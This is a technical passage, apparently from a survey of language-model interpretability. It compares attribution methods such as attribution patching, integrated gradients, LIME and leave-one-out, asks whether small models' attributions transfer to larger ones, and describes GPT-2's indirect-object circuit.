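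Attributions can add up to the correct total and still divide it differently. Suppose the output is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to $x_1$, because it is always the smaller value along the straight line from baseline to input. SHAP, which averages over subsets, attributes ½ each to $x_1$ and $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". They proved that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The baseline is also a choice, and for text it is often a sequence of all-zero embeddings, which corresponds to no actual words.

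### Attribution patching

The same idea works for components inside the model. Neel Nanda developed it while at Anthropic as a fast substitute for activation patching. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt and $a'$ its activation on the altered one. Activation patching measures $M(a') - M(a)$ by running the model with $a'$ in place of $a$. Expanding $M$ around $a$ gives

$$M(a') = M(a) + (a' - a)\cdot\nabla_a M(a) + \tfrac12 (a'-a)^{\top} H\,(a'-a) + \dots,$$

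where $H$ contains the second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the linear part:

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\nabla_a M(a).$$

One forward pass on each prompt gives $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Applying the formula to each component then takes only a subtraction and some multiplication. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) also applies the formula to the connections between components.

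In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) count 528 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-3. Patching them one at a time takes 528 runs for each pair of prompts. According to Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the gradient approximation takes about as much as four runs, less than a hundredth of the compute for 528.

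The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 has 1,056 of these components, twice as many as the small model, and each run takes roughly eight times the computation. Exact patching therefore takes about 16 times as much computation as it does in the small model, while the approximation takes about eight times as much.

The speed-up grows when researchers look at smaller parts. GPT-2's largest version has 1,200 heads, and patching each one separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Nanda puts the speed-up at 30,000 times. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example from Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. A 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion activations to patch, counting each neuron separately at each position.

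### Where the approximation fails

A linear approximation of a curve is unreliable over a long distance, and the error depends on the starting point. Suppose a component's output $a$ feeds into $\min(a, 1)$. If patching changes $a$ from 2 to 0, the estimated effect is 0 because the gradient at 2 is 0, but the true effect is −1. If patching changes $a$ from 0 to 2, the estimated effect is 2 because the gradient at 0 is 1, but the true effect is 1.

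Nanda found that the estimates in the smallest GPT-2 were good for the outputs of individual heads and for most layers. They were bad for the whole residual stream, where a patch replaces everything at once, and for the first feed-forward layer. He recommended using the method to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then check by other means.

Underestimating an important component is worse than overestimating an unimportant one, because researchers will probably test the component with the high estimate and find the mistake. Kramár and colleagues traced many of these underestimates to saturated attention. Suppose a head chooses between two earlier words, and the patch moves the difference in their scores from +6 to −6. The attention weight on the first word falls from 0.998 to 0.002. But the slope at +6 is only about 0.0025, so the linear estimate is a fall of 0.03, and a complete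 reversal of attention looks negligible. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.

They also found that the estimate can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component raises the log-odds by 10 directly and lowers them by 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1. Overestimating the indirect part by 10%, as 9.9, reduces the estimate to 0.1. AtP\* counters this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the results. The extra passes offset some of the compute saved, particularly in deep models.

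Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the altered prompt swapped a name. In another it recalled facts, and the altered prompt had a random token in one position. They took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. Four models did both tasks:

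| Model | Names | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million | 22.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 14.8% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 19.8% | 53.2% |

The error doesn't rise steadily with size here. The difference between the columns is much larger, but its cause is unclear because the two tasks also used different kinds of alteration. A random token may disturb the activations more than another name does.

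Errors of this size can change which heads a researcher includes in a circuit. One head in the smallest GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect on the names task but 27th by the approximation, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Adding the second-derivative term from the expansion moved it up to 12th. This correction requires an extra backward pass, and Zhang and Wang reduce the added computation by applying it only where the term is large compared with the original estimate. In Pythia, however, a single correction overshot and raised the error on names from 22.3% to 47.5%, and only splitting the change into several steps brought it down to 18.0%. On facts, even five steps reduced Llama's error only from 53.2% to 48.7%.

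Another remedy is to patch some components exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many components' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They patched a small sample, added the median error to the estimates for the unpatched components, and used the remaining computing time to check the largest estimates. For neurons in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. The method also reduced errors in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate estimates of single components' effects don't guarantee that those components together form a faithful circuit.

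### Memory and time

Before computing any gradient, a researcher has to load the model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights need this much memory:

| Model size | Memory for weights |
|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 0.25 GB |
| 7 billion | 14 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB |

An ordinary laptop can hold the smallest GPT-2. A 70-billion-parameter model fills an H200 GPU with its weights alone, and a 405-billion-parameter model needs six.

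The activations come on top of that. When a model only generates text, the software can discard most of a layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. For a backward pass it has to keep them until the calculation returns to that layer. Take a model with 80 layers, residual-stream vectors of 8,192 numbers and a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Storing one such vector per token and layer takes

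$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 1{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.3\text{ GB}.$$

The values inside the feed-forward layers and attention heads add several times as much. If each layer has 64 heads and the software stores every attention weight, the attention weights take another 10.2 GB. Each head compares every pair of positions, so doubling the prompt length quadruples the memory these weights need. Even in the smallest GPT-2, which has 144 heads, the attention weights for 1,000 tokens take 0.29 GB, more than the model's own weights. Software can save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them during the backward pass, but this takes more time.

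Integrated gradients mainly take time, because the software can process the points on the line one after another and reuse the same memory. Sundararajan and colleagues used 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input. If each consists of a forward pass and a backward pass that takes twice as much computation, explaining one prediction takes as much computation as 60 to 900 forward passes. Explaining a 300-word reply token by token would take several hundred times as much.

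The compute required rises again when researchers apply the method inside the model. Zhang and Wang estimate that computing integrated gradients separately for each attention head, with ten steps, would take about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion parameters or more. Their single correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) uses a related method that needs a forward and a backward pass for every layer and every stretch of text, and cites this compute requirement as an obstacle to studying longer contexts.

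More GPUs and more time can meet all of these requirements for open models, but outsiders cannot get gradients from closed models.

### Leave-one-out ablation and LIME

For closed models, researchers can still change the prompt and observe the output. Leave-one-out ablation removes one part at a time:

$$S_{\text{LOO}}(i) = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without part $i$. A 20-word review needs 21 calls to the model, one for the full text and one for each deletion. The method is simple and measures a real effect, but it has the same problem with duplicates as ablating one head at a time. If a review contains both "delight" and "wonderful", and either is enough for the answer "positive", both score 0. Deletion can also leave an ungrammatical sentence, and the output may change for that reason alone.

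LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, removes several words at a time. It

1. creates many versions of the text, each with a random set of words missing;
2. asks the model for its output on each version;
3. fits a simple linear formula that predicts the output from which words are present, giving more weight to versions close to the original.

If $z_i$ is 1 when word $i$ is present and 0 when it is missing, the fit minimises

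$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(F(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2,$$

where $\pi(z)$ is the weight for closeness. Each coefficient $w_i$ is the score of a word. In the example with two duplicate words, the four versions give outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 0. An equally weighted fit gives each word ½, where leave-one-out gave 0. However, a linear formula can't show that the words are substitutes. Two words that only work together would also get ½ each.

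The commonly used LIME software samples 5,000 versions of the prompt by default. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, that is up to 10 million tokens of input to explain one answer. Using fewer samples costs less but makes the scores vary more between runs. The number of calls depends on the prompt's length and the precision required, not on the model's size, although providers usually charge more per call for larger models.

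Both methods need a number for $F$, but some APIs return only text, so the researcher has to estimate the probability by running the same prompt many times. If the model answers "positive" 80% of the time, detecting a change of 5 percentage points with reasonable confidence takes about 500 answers for each version of the prompt. Leave-one-out on the 20-word review would need more than 10,000 calls. A researcher comparing an open model such as GPT-2 with a closed one such as OpenAI's InstructGPT must therefore either use these slower methods on both or compare scores that come from different methods.

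### Finding the demonstration that mattered

In-context learning is a hard test for attribution because the answer depends on what the model infers from the demonstrations as well as on the final question. Ye and colleagues built tasks in which one demonstration should matter most. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which fits both adding two letters and doubling their number. A single demonstration, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. Given "i", the model should then answer "iii".

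Four other tasks had the same structure. In one, the model had to decide whether to pick the letter in a certain position or the letter that differed from the rest. In another, it had to decide whether a label depended on the verb or on its object. The sixth task only required looking up a value from an earlier pair. Each task had 360 questions. Ye and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models, three Gemma 2 models and Mistral 7B, with sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on the tasks and analysed only correct answers. The unmodified models showed similar patterns.

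The researchers added up the scores of all the tokens in each demonstration and checked whether the key demonstration ranked first or in the top two. With ten demonstrations, guessing would succeed 10% and 20% of the time, respectively. Leave-one-out generally did best, as expected on tasks that depend on one demonstration. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm tended to do best, and integrated gradients had the lowest accuracy on all six tasks. Every method had trouble with some tasks, including the verb-or-object one.

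Even leave-one-out was far from perfect. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, it gave these results:

| Task | Key demonstration first | In the top two |
|---|---|---|
| Position or odd letter | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| Add or double | 92.2% | 93.1% |
| Verb or object | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| Tense or article | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Adjective or title case | 51.1% | 59.0% |

To find out why, the team removed the key demonstration. On the first task, Gemma was still right 98.0% of the time when the rule was to pick a position, but only 0.5% when the rule was to pick the odd letter. It evidently had a default rule. When that rule was correct, removing the key demonstration made almost no difference, so leave-one-out gave the demonstration a low score.

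It's debatable whether that counts as an error. A person needs the demonstration to deduce the rule, but the model would have given the same answer without it, so a low score may be faithful to what the model did. The benchmark therefore measures both how closely a model's reasoning follows the intended logic and how good the attribution method is.

Ye and colleagues report that gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, while asking the model to name the most helpful demonstration worked better on them, especially in the position and look-up tasks. Larger models may have less informative gradients, or they may rely more on default rules. In either case, a method that works on a 2-billion-parameter model may not work as well on one with 27 billion. The study had to leave out the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because of the computation required.

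As the number of demonstrations in the prompt rose from 10 to 100 in the smallest Gemma, gradient methods kept their accuracy or improved, even though a random guess was less likely to be right, while asking the model directly became less reliable. Letting the model reason in writing before answering caused problems for all the attribution methods. In one such test with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the gradient norm ranked the key demonstration first only 12.4% of the time, and integrated gradients 8.9%. Leave-one-out assigned 82.1% of its total score to the model's own reasoning text instead of the demonstrations.

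Integrated gradients may have performed poorly because of the path it follows from the baseline to the input. Points between an all-zero baseline and the embedding of "excellent" might resemble weaker praise. But a point halfway between an all-zero prompt and a set of ten demonstrations may not represent any recognisable task, so the gradients there are little help in explaining the task the model is doing. Replacing the zeros with padding tokens made the results worse.

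*Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, a 2025 ICLR workshop paper by Datta, Wang and colleagues, is more favourable. It found that the method reliably captured how much individual demonstrations influenced the prediction. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a method can measure influence well and still fail to single out the demonstration that logically settles the rule.

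Datta and colleagues also found that later demonstrations generally received higher scores. Methods that don't use gradients gave similar results, and Gao and Gao's label-reading heads also favoured recent labels, so the models may really rely more on later demonstrations. But the attribution method could also contribute to the pattern. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that attribution methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, had different position preferences on the same BERT-type models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which covers models with up to 7 billion parameters, also found that different methods showed opposite preferences, and advises caution about attributing those preferences to the model.

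Scrambling the text doesn't show whether a positional pattern comes from the model or from the scoring method, because either kind could survive it. *Layer-wise Positional Bias* found that scores by position stayed almost the same when the words were in a different order, with a correlation above 0.99, and took this as evidence of a pattern inside the model. A better test would be to move one demonstration through every position and compare its gradient score with the effect of deleting it there. If the score rises towards the end of the prompt and the effect of deletion doesn't, the scoring method is the more likely source of the bias.

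## Whether small and large models rely on the same parts of a prompt

A researcher who can't compute gradients for a closed model can compute them for a small open one. The resulting scores are informative about the closed model only if both models rely on the same parts of the prompt.

### GPT-2 and InstructGPT with flipped labels

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023, cited in some later work as Li et al.) made an early comparison in *Towards Understanding In-Context Learning with Contrastive Demonstrations and Saliency Maps*. They gave several models four demonstrations, two positive and two negative, and asked them to classify reviews as positive or negative. In one version of the prompt, they flipped the labels.

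When the labels in the demonstrations are flipped, a model that learns the labelling from them should reverse its answers, and its accuracy against the true labels should fall. On 288 reviews, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, fell from 96% to 73% with four flipped demonstrations and to 17% with eight. InstructGPT's accuracy fell less, to around 60% with eight. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, was much less accurate to begin with. Given eight demonstrations, it labelled almost every review "negative".

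For 20 reviews, the researchers also computed attribution scores for the labels in the four-demonstration prompts. In GPT-2, flipping the labels lowered their average score for all 20 reviews (p < 0.001). In InstructGPT, it raised the average for 16 of the 20, but the change wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.23). Zhao and colleagues described this in their survey as a contrast between smaller and larger models, and called for tests on more models, tasks and datasets.

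The study compared only one small model with one large one, and the two differed in much more than size. Xu and colleagues used integrated gradients for GPT-2 but LIME for InstructGPT, because InstructGPT was closed. To save money, they gave LIME only five altered versions of each prompt instead of the usual 5,000. Five outputs can't determine separate scores for the dozens of words in a prompt, and many words got a score of zero. All 20 prompts also shared the same four demonstrations, so they are closer to repeated measurements of one prompt than to 20 independent tests.

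Another part of the study suggests that noise was a problem. The researchers replaced sentiment words in the demonstrations with neutral ones. In GPT-2, the original words scored higher than their replacements for all 20 reviews, but in InstructGPT they scored at least as high for only nine. InstructGPT may have relied little on those words, since neutralising them hardly affected its accuracy. Xu and colleagues point out that the many zeros from LIME could also explain the result.

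The models also differ in training, since GPT-2 is a base model and InstructGPT is an assistant model. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the flipped labels far more than InstructGPT did, although Xu and colleagues treat the two as equal in size, so training can evidently change this behaviour a lot. Because GPT-2 barely did the task, its scores may not describe how a small model classifies reviews at all. A fairer comparison would apply one method to every model, on a task that most of them can do.

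### One measure for eleven models

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison at Meta in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They used leave-one-out ablation, removing one part of the prompt at a time and measuring how the log-odds between two answers changed. This works on a closed model if its API returns log-probabilities. The APIs for Claude and the GPT-5 models don't, so the study excludes them.

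The researchers ran five models on their own hardware: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion. The other six, which they used through APIs, were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llamas, two of them with 70 billion parameters. The larger Llamas have public weights, but the researchers treated them as closed.

The main test was BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about Wikipedia passages. Suppose the question is whether people can drive across a certain bridge, and one sentence of the passage mentions its road. A small model might favour "true" by 4 nats with that sentence and by 1 nat without it, so the sentence's attribution is 3. A large model might favour "true" by 9 nats with the sentence and by 2 without it, an attribution of 7. The 3,270 prompts had 27,516 parts to delete in total, including the instructions and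 the questions.

Write $\ell$ for a model's log-odds on every prompt and $\Delta\ell$ for its attributions. For a small model $S$ and a target $T$, the two measures of agreement are

$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T), \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary correlation. Its square is the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line formula can predict from the other's. A difference in scale, like the one between 3 and 7 in the example, therefore doesn't count as disagreement. This matters because GPT-4.1's log-odds can exceed 30 nats, while those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama stay below 10.

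Over all 55 pairs of models, the median agreement was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions, so in a typical pair, one model's attributions predict less than half of the variation in the other's. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution agreement fell to 0.168.

Random variation explains almost none of this. The five local models give identical results every time. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 don't, but their attributions correlate at about 0.95 across repeated runs, and correcting for the noise raises the median only from 0.451 to 0.455. The drop from sentences to words is just as large among the local models. A hosted model can change over time, though. Gemini gave the same results in five repeated runs, but these correlated at only 0.925 with a run from about two months earlier.

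Some of the agreement has nothing to do with what the sentences contain. For instance, deleting the question tends to weaken whatever answer a model gave. To measure this, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's scores among parts of the same type and position, in prompts where the pair of models had given the same answers. An agreement of 0.175 remained. For sentences from the passage alone, agreement was 0.404 before the shuffle and 0.017 after it, so the models seem to respond to some of the same evidence in these sentences.

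The APIs also returned log-probabilities for only the 19 most likely tokens. If a model is nearly certain of "true", "false" may not be among them, and the log-odds between the two can't be calculated. The researchers dropped such cases, which removed about 5% of the prompt parts in a typical pair of one local and one hosted model, but about 25% in pairs involving GPT-4.1. The results therefore provide little evidence about the cases in which the hosted model was most confident.

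### Holding the correct answer fixed

The figures of 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions aren't on a common scale, as Chlenski and colleagues show in their revision of November 2026. The gap between them therefore doesn't by itself show that models often give the same answer for different reasons, which is roughly what Chlenski and colleagues concluded at first.

The difficulty is that BoolQ mixes questions whose answer is "true" with questions whose answer is "false". Imagine two models whose log-odds average +5 nats on true questions and −5 on false ones, with equal numbers of each. Around those averages, each model's values vary with a standard deviation of 2, independently of the other model's. The variance between the groups is 25 and the variance within them is 4, so

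$$r = \frac{25}{25 + 4} \approx 0.86, \qquad r^2 \approx 0.74.$$

But within each group the correlation is zero. The overall correlation is high only because both models can usually tell true from false. An attribution is the difference between two log-odds on the same question, so this effect mostly cancels out.

The revision therefore recomputed both measures with the correct answer held fixed:

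| Questions | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is true, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is false, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap between prediction agreement and attribution agreement narrows once the answer is fixed, and reverses when both models are right. In that case, prediction agreement was higher in only three of the 55 model pairs on true questions and two on false ones. So when two models both answer correctly, they are usually more alike in which sentences they rely on than in how confident they are.

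Overall attribution agreement is still low, at 0.451, so a small model's attribution scores remain an unreliable guide to a large model's. But prediction agreement is a better screening tool than the original gap suggested, because model pairs that ranked high on it also tended to rank high on attribution agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Someone choosing among several small models could start with the one whose log-odds most closely follow the large model's.

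### Equal movements with different effects

The geometry of the last layer shows how one sentence can matter in two models without having the same effect. A model computes the log-odds as the dot product of its final vector $z$ with a readout direction $v$, the difference between the output vectors for "true" and "false". Let $\Delta z$ be the final vector for the full prompt minus the one without the sentence. Then

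$$\Delta\ell = \Delta z \cdot v = \lVert \Delta z \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the movement and the readout direction.

Take two models whose final vectors both move by a length of 2, with a readout direction of length 1 in each. If the cosines are 0.5 and −0.1, the attributions are

$$2 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 1.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 \times 1 \times (-0.1) = -0.2.$$

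The sentence changed both vectors by the same amount, but it added one nat in favour of "true" in one model and counted slightly against "true" in the other.

Among the five local models, the lengths of the movements agreed well (median $r^2$ of 0.843), but the cosines agreed poorly (0.201). Chlenski and colleagues originally took this as the reason attributions differ, but their revision weakens that explanation. Much of the agreement on length arose because deleting an instruction moves every model's vector a long way. For passage sentences alone, agreement was 0.599 for lengths, 0.137 for cosines and 0.394 for attributions, so attributions agreed better than cosines did.

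The two models' cosines can differ on most sentences while their attributions agree on the few that matter, because many deletions hardly move the vector. If a deletion moves the vector by 0.01 in both models, and the cosine is 0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other, the directions differ greatly, but the attributions are 0.005 and −0.005, both practically zero.

The researchers also applied the final readout to earlier layers of the local models. Lengths agreed well through most of the network. For the effects on the log-odds, $r^2$ was at most about 0.08 in the first 55% of the layers, then rose to about 0.40 at the end. With a random direction in place of the readout, $r^2$ at the end was about 0.11, so roughly a quarter of the final figure isn't specific to the choice between "true" and "false". The results for earlier layers call for some caution, because nothing in training makes those layers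 readable in this way.

### Similar attention patterns

Attention weights show which earlier positions each head reads from. Averaged over all heads and layers, the weights from the final position agreed at 0.904 across the local models, but they predicted at most 0.005 of the variation in another model's attributions. Even the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which did the task badly, attended to much the same text as the larger models.

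One reason is that attention weights are never negative. Suppose a sentence supporting "true" and a sentence supporting "false" each get 20% of the attention, and their attributions are +3 and −3. The weights are equal, so we can't tell from them which way either sentence pushes the answer. A weight also shows only how much a head reads from a position. The effect on the answer depends on what the head reads there and on what later layers do with it.

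Attention predicts the size of an effect a little better when the sign is ignored. For passage sentences, it explained 12% to 14% of the variation, or 9% to 11% after adjusting for longer sentences getting more attention. A more elaborate measure that follows attention through successive layers explained only 2%. How far the final vector moved explained 42.5%, or 39.8% after the same adjustment. Similar attention maps in a small and a large model are therefore weak evidence that the two use the text in the same way.

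### The effect of size and family

The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen was the outlier in both its predictions and its attributions. Its log-odds for true and false questions overlapped heavily, while most of the models with at least 3 billion parameters separated the two clearly. Like GPT-2 in the 2023 study, it can't do the task, so an explanation of its answers mostly describes how a model behaves when it lacks that ability.

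Above that size, the results don't show agreement declining steadily as the size gap between two models grows. In the original version of the study, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwens had the highest attribution agreement of any local pair, at 0.560. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's median agreement with the three larger Llamas was 0.450, almost exactly the median for all pairs, even though two of the three are nearly nine times its size. Pairs of a local and a hosted model from different families had a median of 0.393. Models from the same family therefore seem to agree somewhat more, but three pairs that all share one small model are too few to measure how agreement changes with size.

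The effect of size also depends on training. The log-odds of Qwen's base models stayed near zero on BoolQ at every size up to 32 billion parameters, while in the instruction-trained versions the separation between true and false questions grew with size.

### Results on other tasks

BoolQ produced the highest attribution agreement of the tests in the revised study:

| Test | Task | Predictions | Attributions |
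|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a true-or-false question about a passage | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| ANLI, three rounds | Decide whether a statement follows from a text | 0.443–0.531 | 0.265–0.308 |
| WinoGrande | Choose which of two options fills a blank | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| RACE | Choose one of four answers about a passage | 0.791 | 0.334 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, so their figures use an extension of $r^2$ called the RV coefficient, which tends to be higher. The hosted models also left out between 13.5% and 51.0% of the label scores on ANLI, and the researchers filled these in with a low value. Agreement didn't fall steadily across the ANLI rounds, even though each round is harder than the last.

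Models from the same family had more similar attributions than models from different families on every test except WinoGrande. On WinoGrande, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had an attribution agreement of only 0.025 with the larger Llama models. A researcher who had checked the small Llama on BoolQ and then used it to explain a large Llama's answers on WinoGrande would have been badly misled.

On 400 items from the hardest ANLI round, the team also replaced the instructions at the start of the prompt with ones from a program that searches for instructions that improve accuracy. The new instructions raised average prediction agreement from 0.385 to 0.480, but the changes in different models' log-odds agreed at only 0.092. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction agreement of 0.840 under the new instructions, but their log-odds changes agreed at just 0.095. The mixing of correct answers may inflate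 the prediction figures here too, but it can't explain why the models responded so differently to the same new instructions.

### Prompts with one decisive sentence

A small model's explanation may apply well to some prompts even if a median over thousands of prompts doesn't show it. To find these prompts, Chlenski and colleagues calculated how much deleting each passage sentence would weaken the small model's own answer. They called the largest value the model's support on that prompt. High support means that the answer depends heavily on one sentence. The calculation uses only the small model, so a researcher can do it before querying the closed model.

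They then checked how often the small and large models had the same top sentence, the one with the largest effect. These are some of the results:

| Small model | Large model | Top third by support | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | GPT-4o | 82% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | GPT-4.1 | 76% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | GPT-4o | 79% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 82% | 48% |

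Guessing would match about 29% of the time on the prompts in Qwen's top third. Choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question matches 55% to 64% of the time, so part of the agreement comes from word overlap. Pairs of hosted models matched each other on 78% of the prompts in Qwen's top third and 49% of the rest. On this measure, the small models matched the hosted ones about as well as the hosted ones matched each other, so size doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement.

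The small model's confidence could not replace its support as a predictor of matching sentences. When the researchers ranked prompts by how far the small model's log-odds were from zero, the top third had slightly fewer matching sentences than the rest. A model can give an answer with high confidence even when the answer doesn't depend on any single sentence, for example when several sentences repeat the same fact.

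Support is a limited filter because it favors prompts the small model answered "true", which made up more than 80% of the top third. A passage usually states a true answer in one sentence, but a false answer may depend on something the passage never mentions, which deletion can't detect. The method is also weak on the large model's mistakes, where an auditor would most want it. When a hosted model was wrong, its top sentence matched Qwen's on 66% to 80% of the high-support prompts if Qwen gave the same wrong answer, but on only 40% to 49% if Qwen was right.

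### Higher agreement in open-book questions

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, give a much more favourable picture of small models. They wanted leave-one-out scores for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 without running it once for every sentence. They had the large model answer a question about a supporting text, then used a smaller model to measure how the log-probability of that answer changed when they removed each sentence. The small model does not have to produce the answer itself.

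On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, the correlation ($r$) with the large model's scores was 0.94 for a Llama with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion. The corresponding $r^2$ values are about 0.88 and 0.77, both far above the 0.450 for the small Llama on BoolQ.

The type of question probably explains part of the difference. If the answer is a person's name and only one sentence contains it, deleting that sentence makes almost any model much less likely to produce the name. The prompts contain 41 sentences on average, most of them irrelevant, so a few large scores can dominate the correlation. Conditions are similar in BoolQ prompts with high support, where small and large models also agreed most.

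The two studies also explain different outputs, one a choice between "true" and "false" and the other the probability of a fixed text. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that the choice of what to explain changes what a score means, and shows that the same model, prompt and method can produce different attribution maps when the quantity to explain changes. So a high correlation for the likelihood of a written answer doesn't imply that a small model can explain a choice between two labels.

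Liu and colleagues also suggest a safer way to use a small model. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those with unusually large scores in the 70-billion-parameter model. A researcher can therefore use the small model to discard most of the text and the large one to score what is left. This requires some access to the large model, but far fewer runs. Small models from other families, such as Mistral 7B, did somewhat worse at picking out the high-scoring sentences.

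### Agents, open-ended text and demonstrations

A small model may not need to behave like the large one to produce useful attributions. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) tested this on agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools. A second model had to identify which earlier information led to an agent's action. Two Granite models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, reproduced the actions much less often than Qwen3.5-9B, the model that had taken them, but they ranked the correct sources higher than it did.

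However, a source counted as "correct" here if external annotations listed it, regardless of how much it affected the acting model. A second model could therefore score well by picking a relevant document that the agent had ignored. The result shows that small models can find relevant information, which is useful for an audit, but not that they find what the agent used. Liu and colleagues saw something similar on HotpotQA, where their fast approximations matched human annotations more closely than they matched the large model's own scores.

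Measures like those in *Surrogate Fidelity* are also hard to extend to chatbot replies. Log-odds work well when there are two known answers, but there is no obvious equivalent for a 300-word reply. Chlenski and colleagues also tested models on predicting the last word of a passage, using the log-probability of the correct word as the measure. Median agreement was only 0.108 for predictions and 0.115 for attributions. They leave longer text to future work, and warn that deleting parts of a prompt may not be a suitable test for claims about circuits.

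The prompts in their main tests also contain no demonstrations, only instructions and the item to classify. The study therefore can't confirm or rule out what the comparison of GPT-2 with InstructGPT suggested, that flipped labels affect large models more than small ones. Testing that would mean flipping the labels for several sizes of one model family, all trained the same way, and deleting each label in turn to measure its effect on the log-odds.

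## Whether circuits found in small models appear in larger ones

Two models can rely on the same sentence of a prompt but process it with different components. To check whether a small model and a larger one use the same components, researchers need a well-understood circuit in the small model and a way to look for it in the larger one. The most thoroughly studied circuit is in the smallest version of GPT-2.

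### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The log-odds averaged 3.56 nats, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the other.

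One way to do the task is to list the names, discard any that occur twice and output the one that remains. The researchers found 26 attention heads that do roughly this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads do the same job by another route, with help from heads that attend to the previous token.
2. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") read this information from the second "John". Their output changes the queries of the name-mover heads so that those heads attend less to "John".
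3. The name-mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and copy that name to the output.

The circuit also has negative name movers, which lower the log-odds of the correct name, and backup heads for the name movers.

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, but the position matters more. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes this task, the formula that best predicts the log-odds gives the position signal a weight of 2.31 and the name signal 0.99.

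Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component, while path patching changes it only along chosen paths, such as the direct one from the head to the logits. This separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. The replacement values came from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. Only a few heads in late layers had a large direct effect on the output. The team then looked for heads that affected the queries of those heads, and continued back to the start of the circuit.

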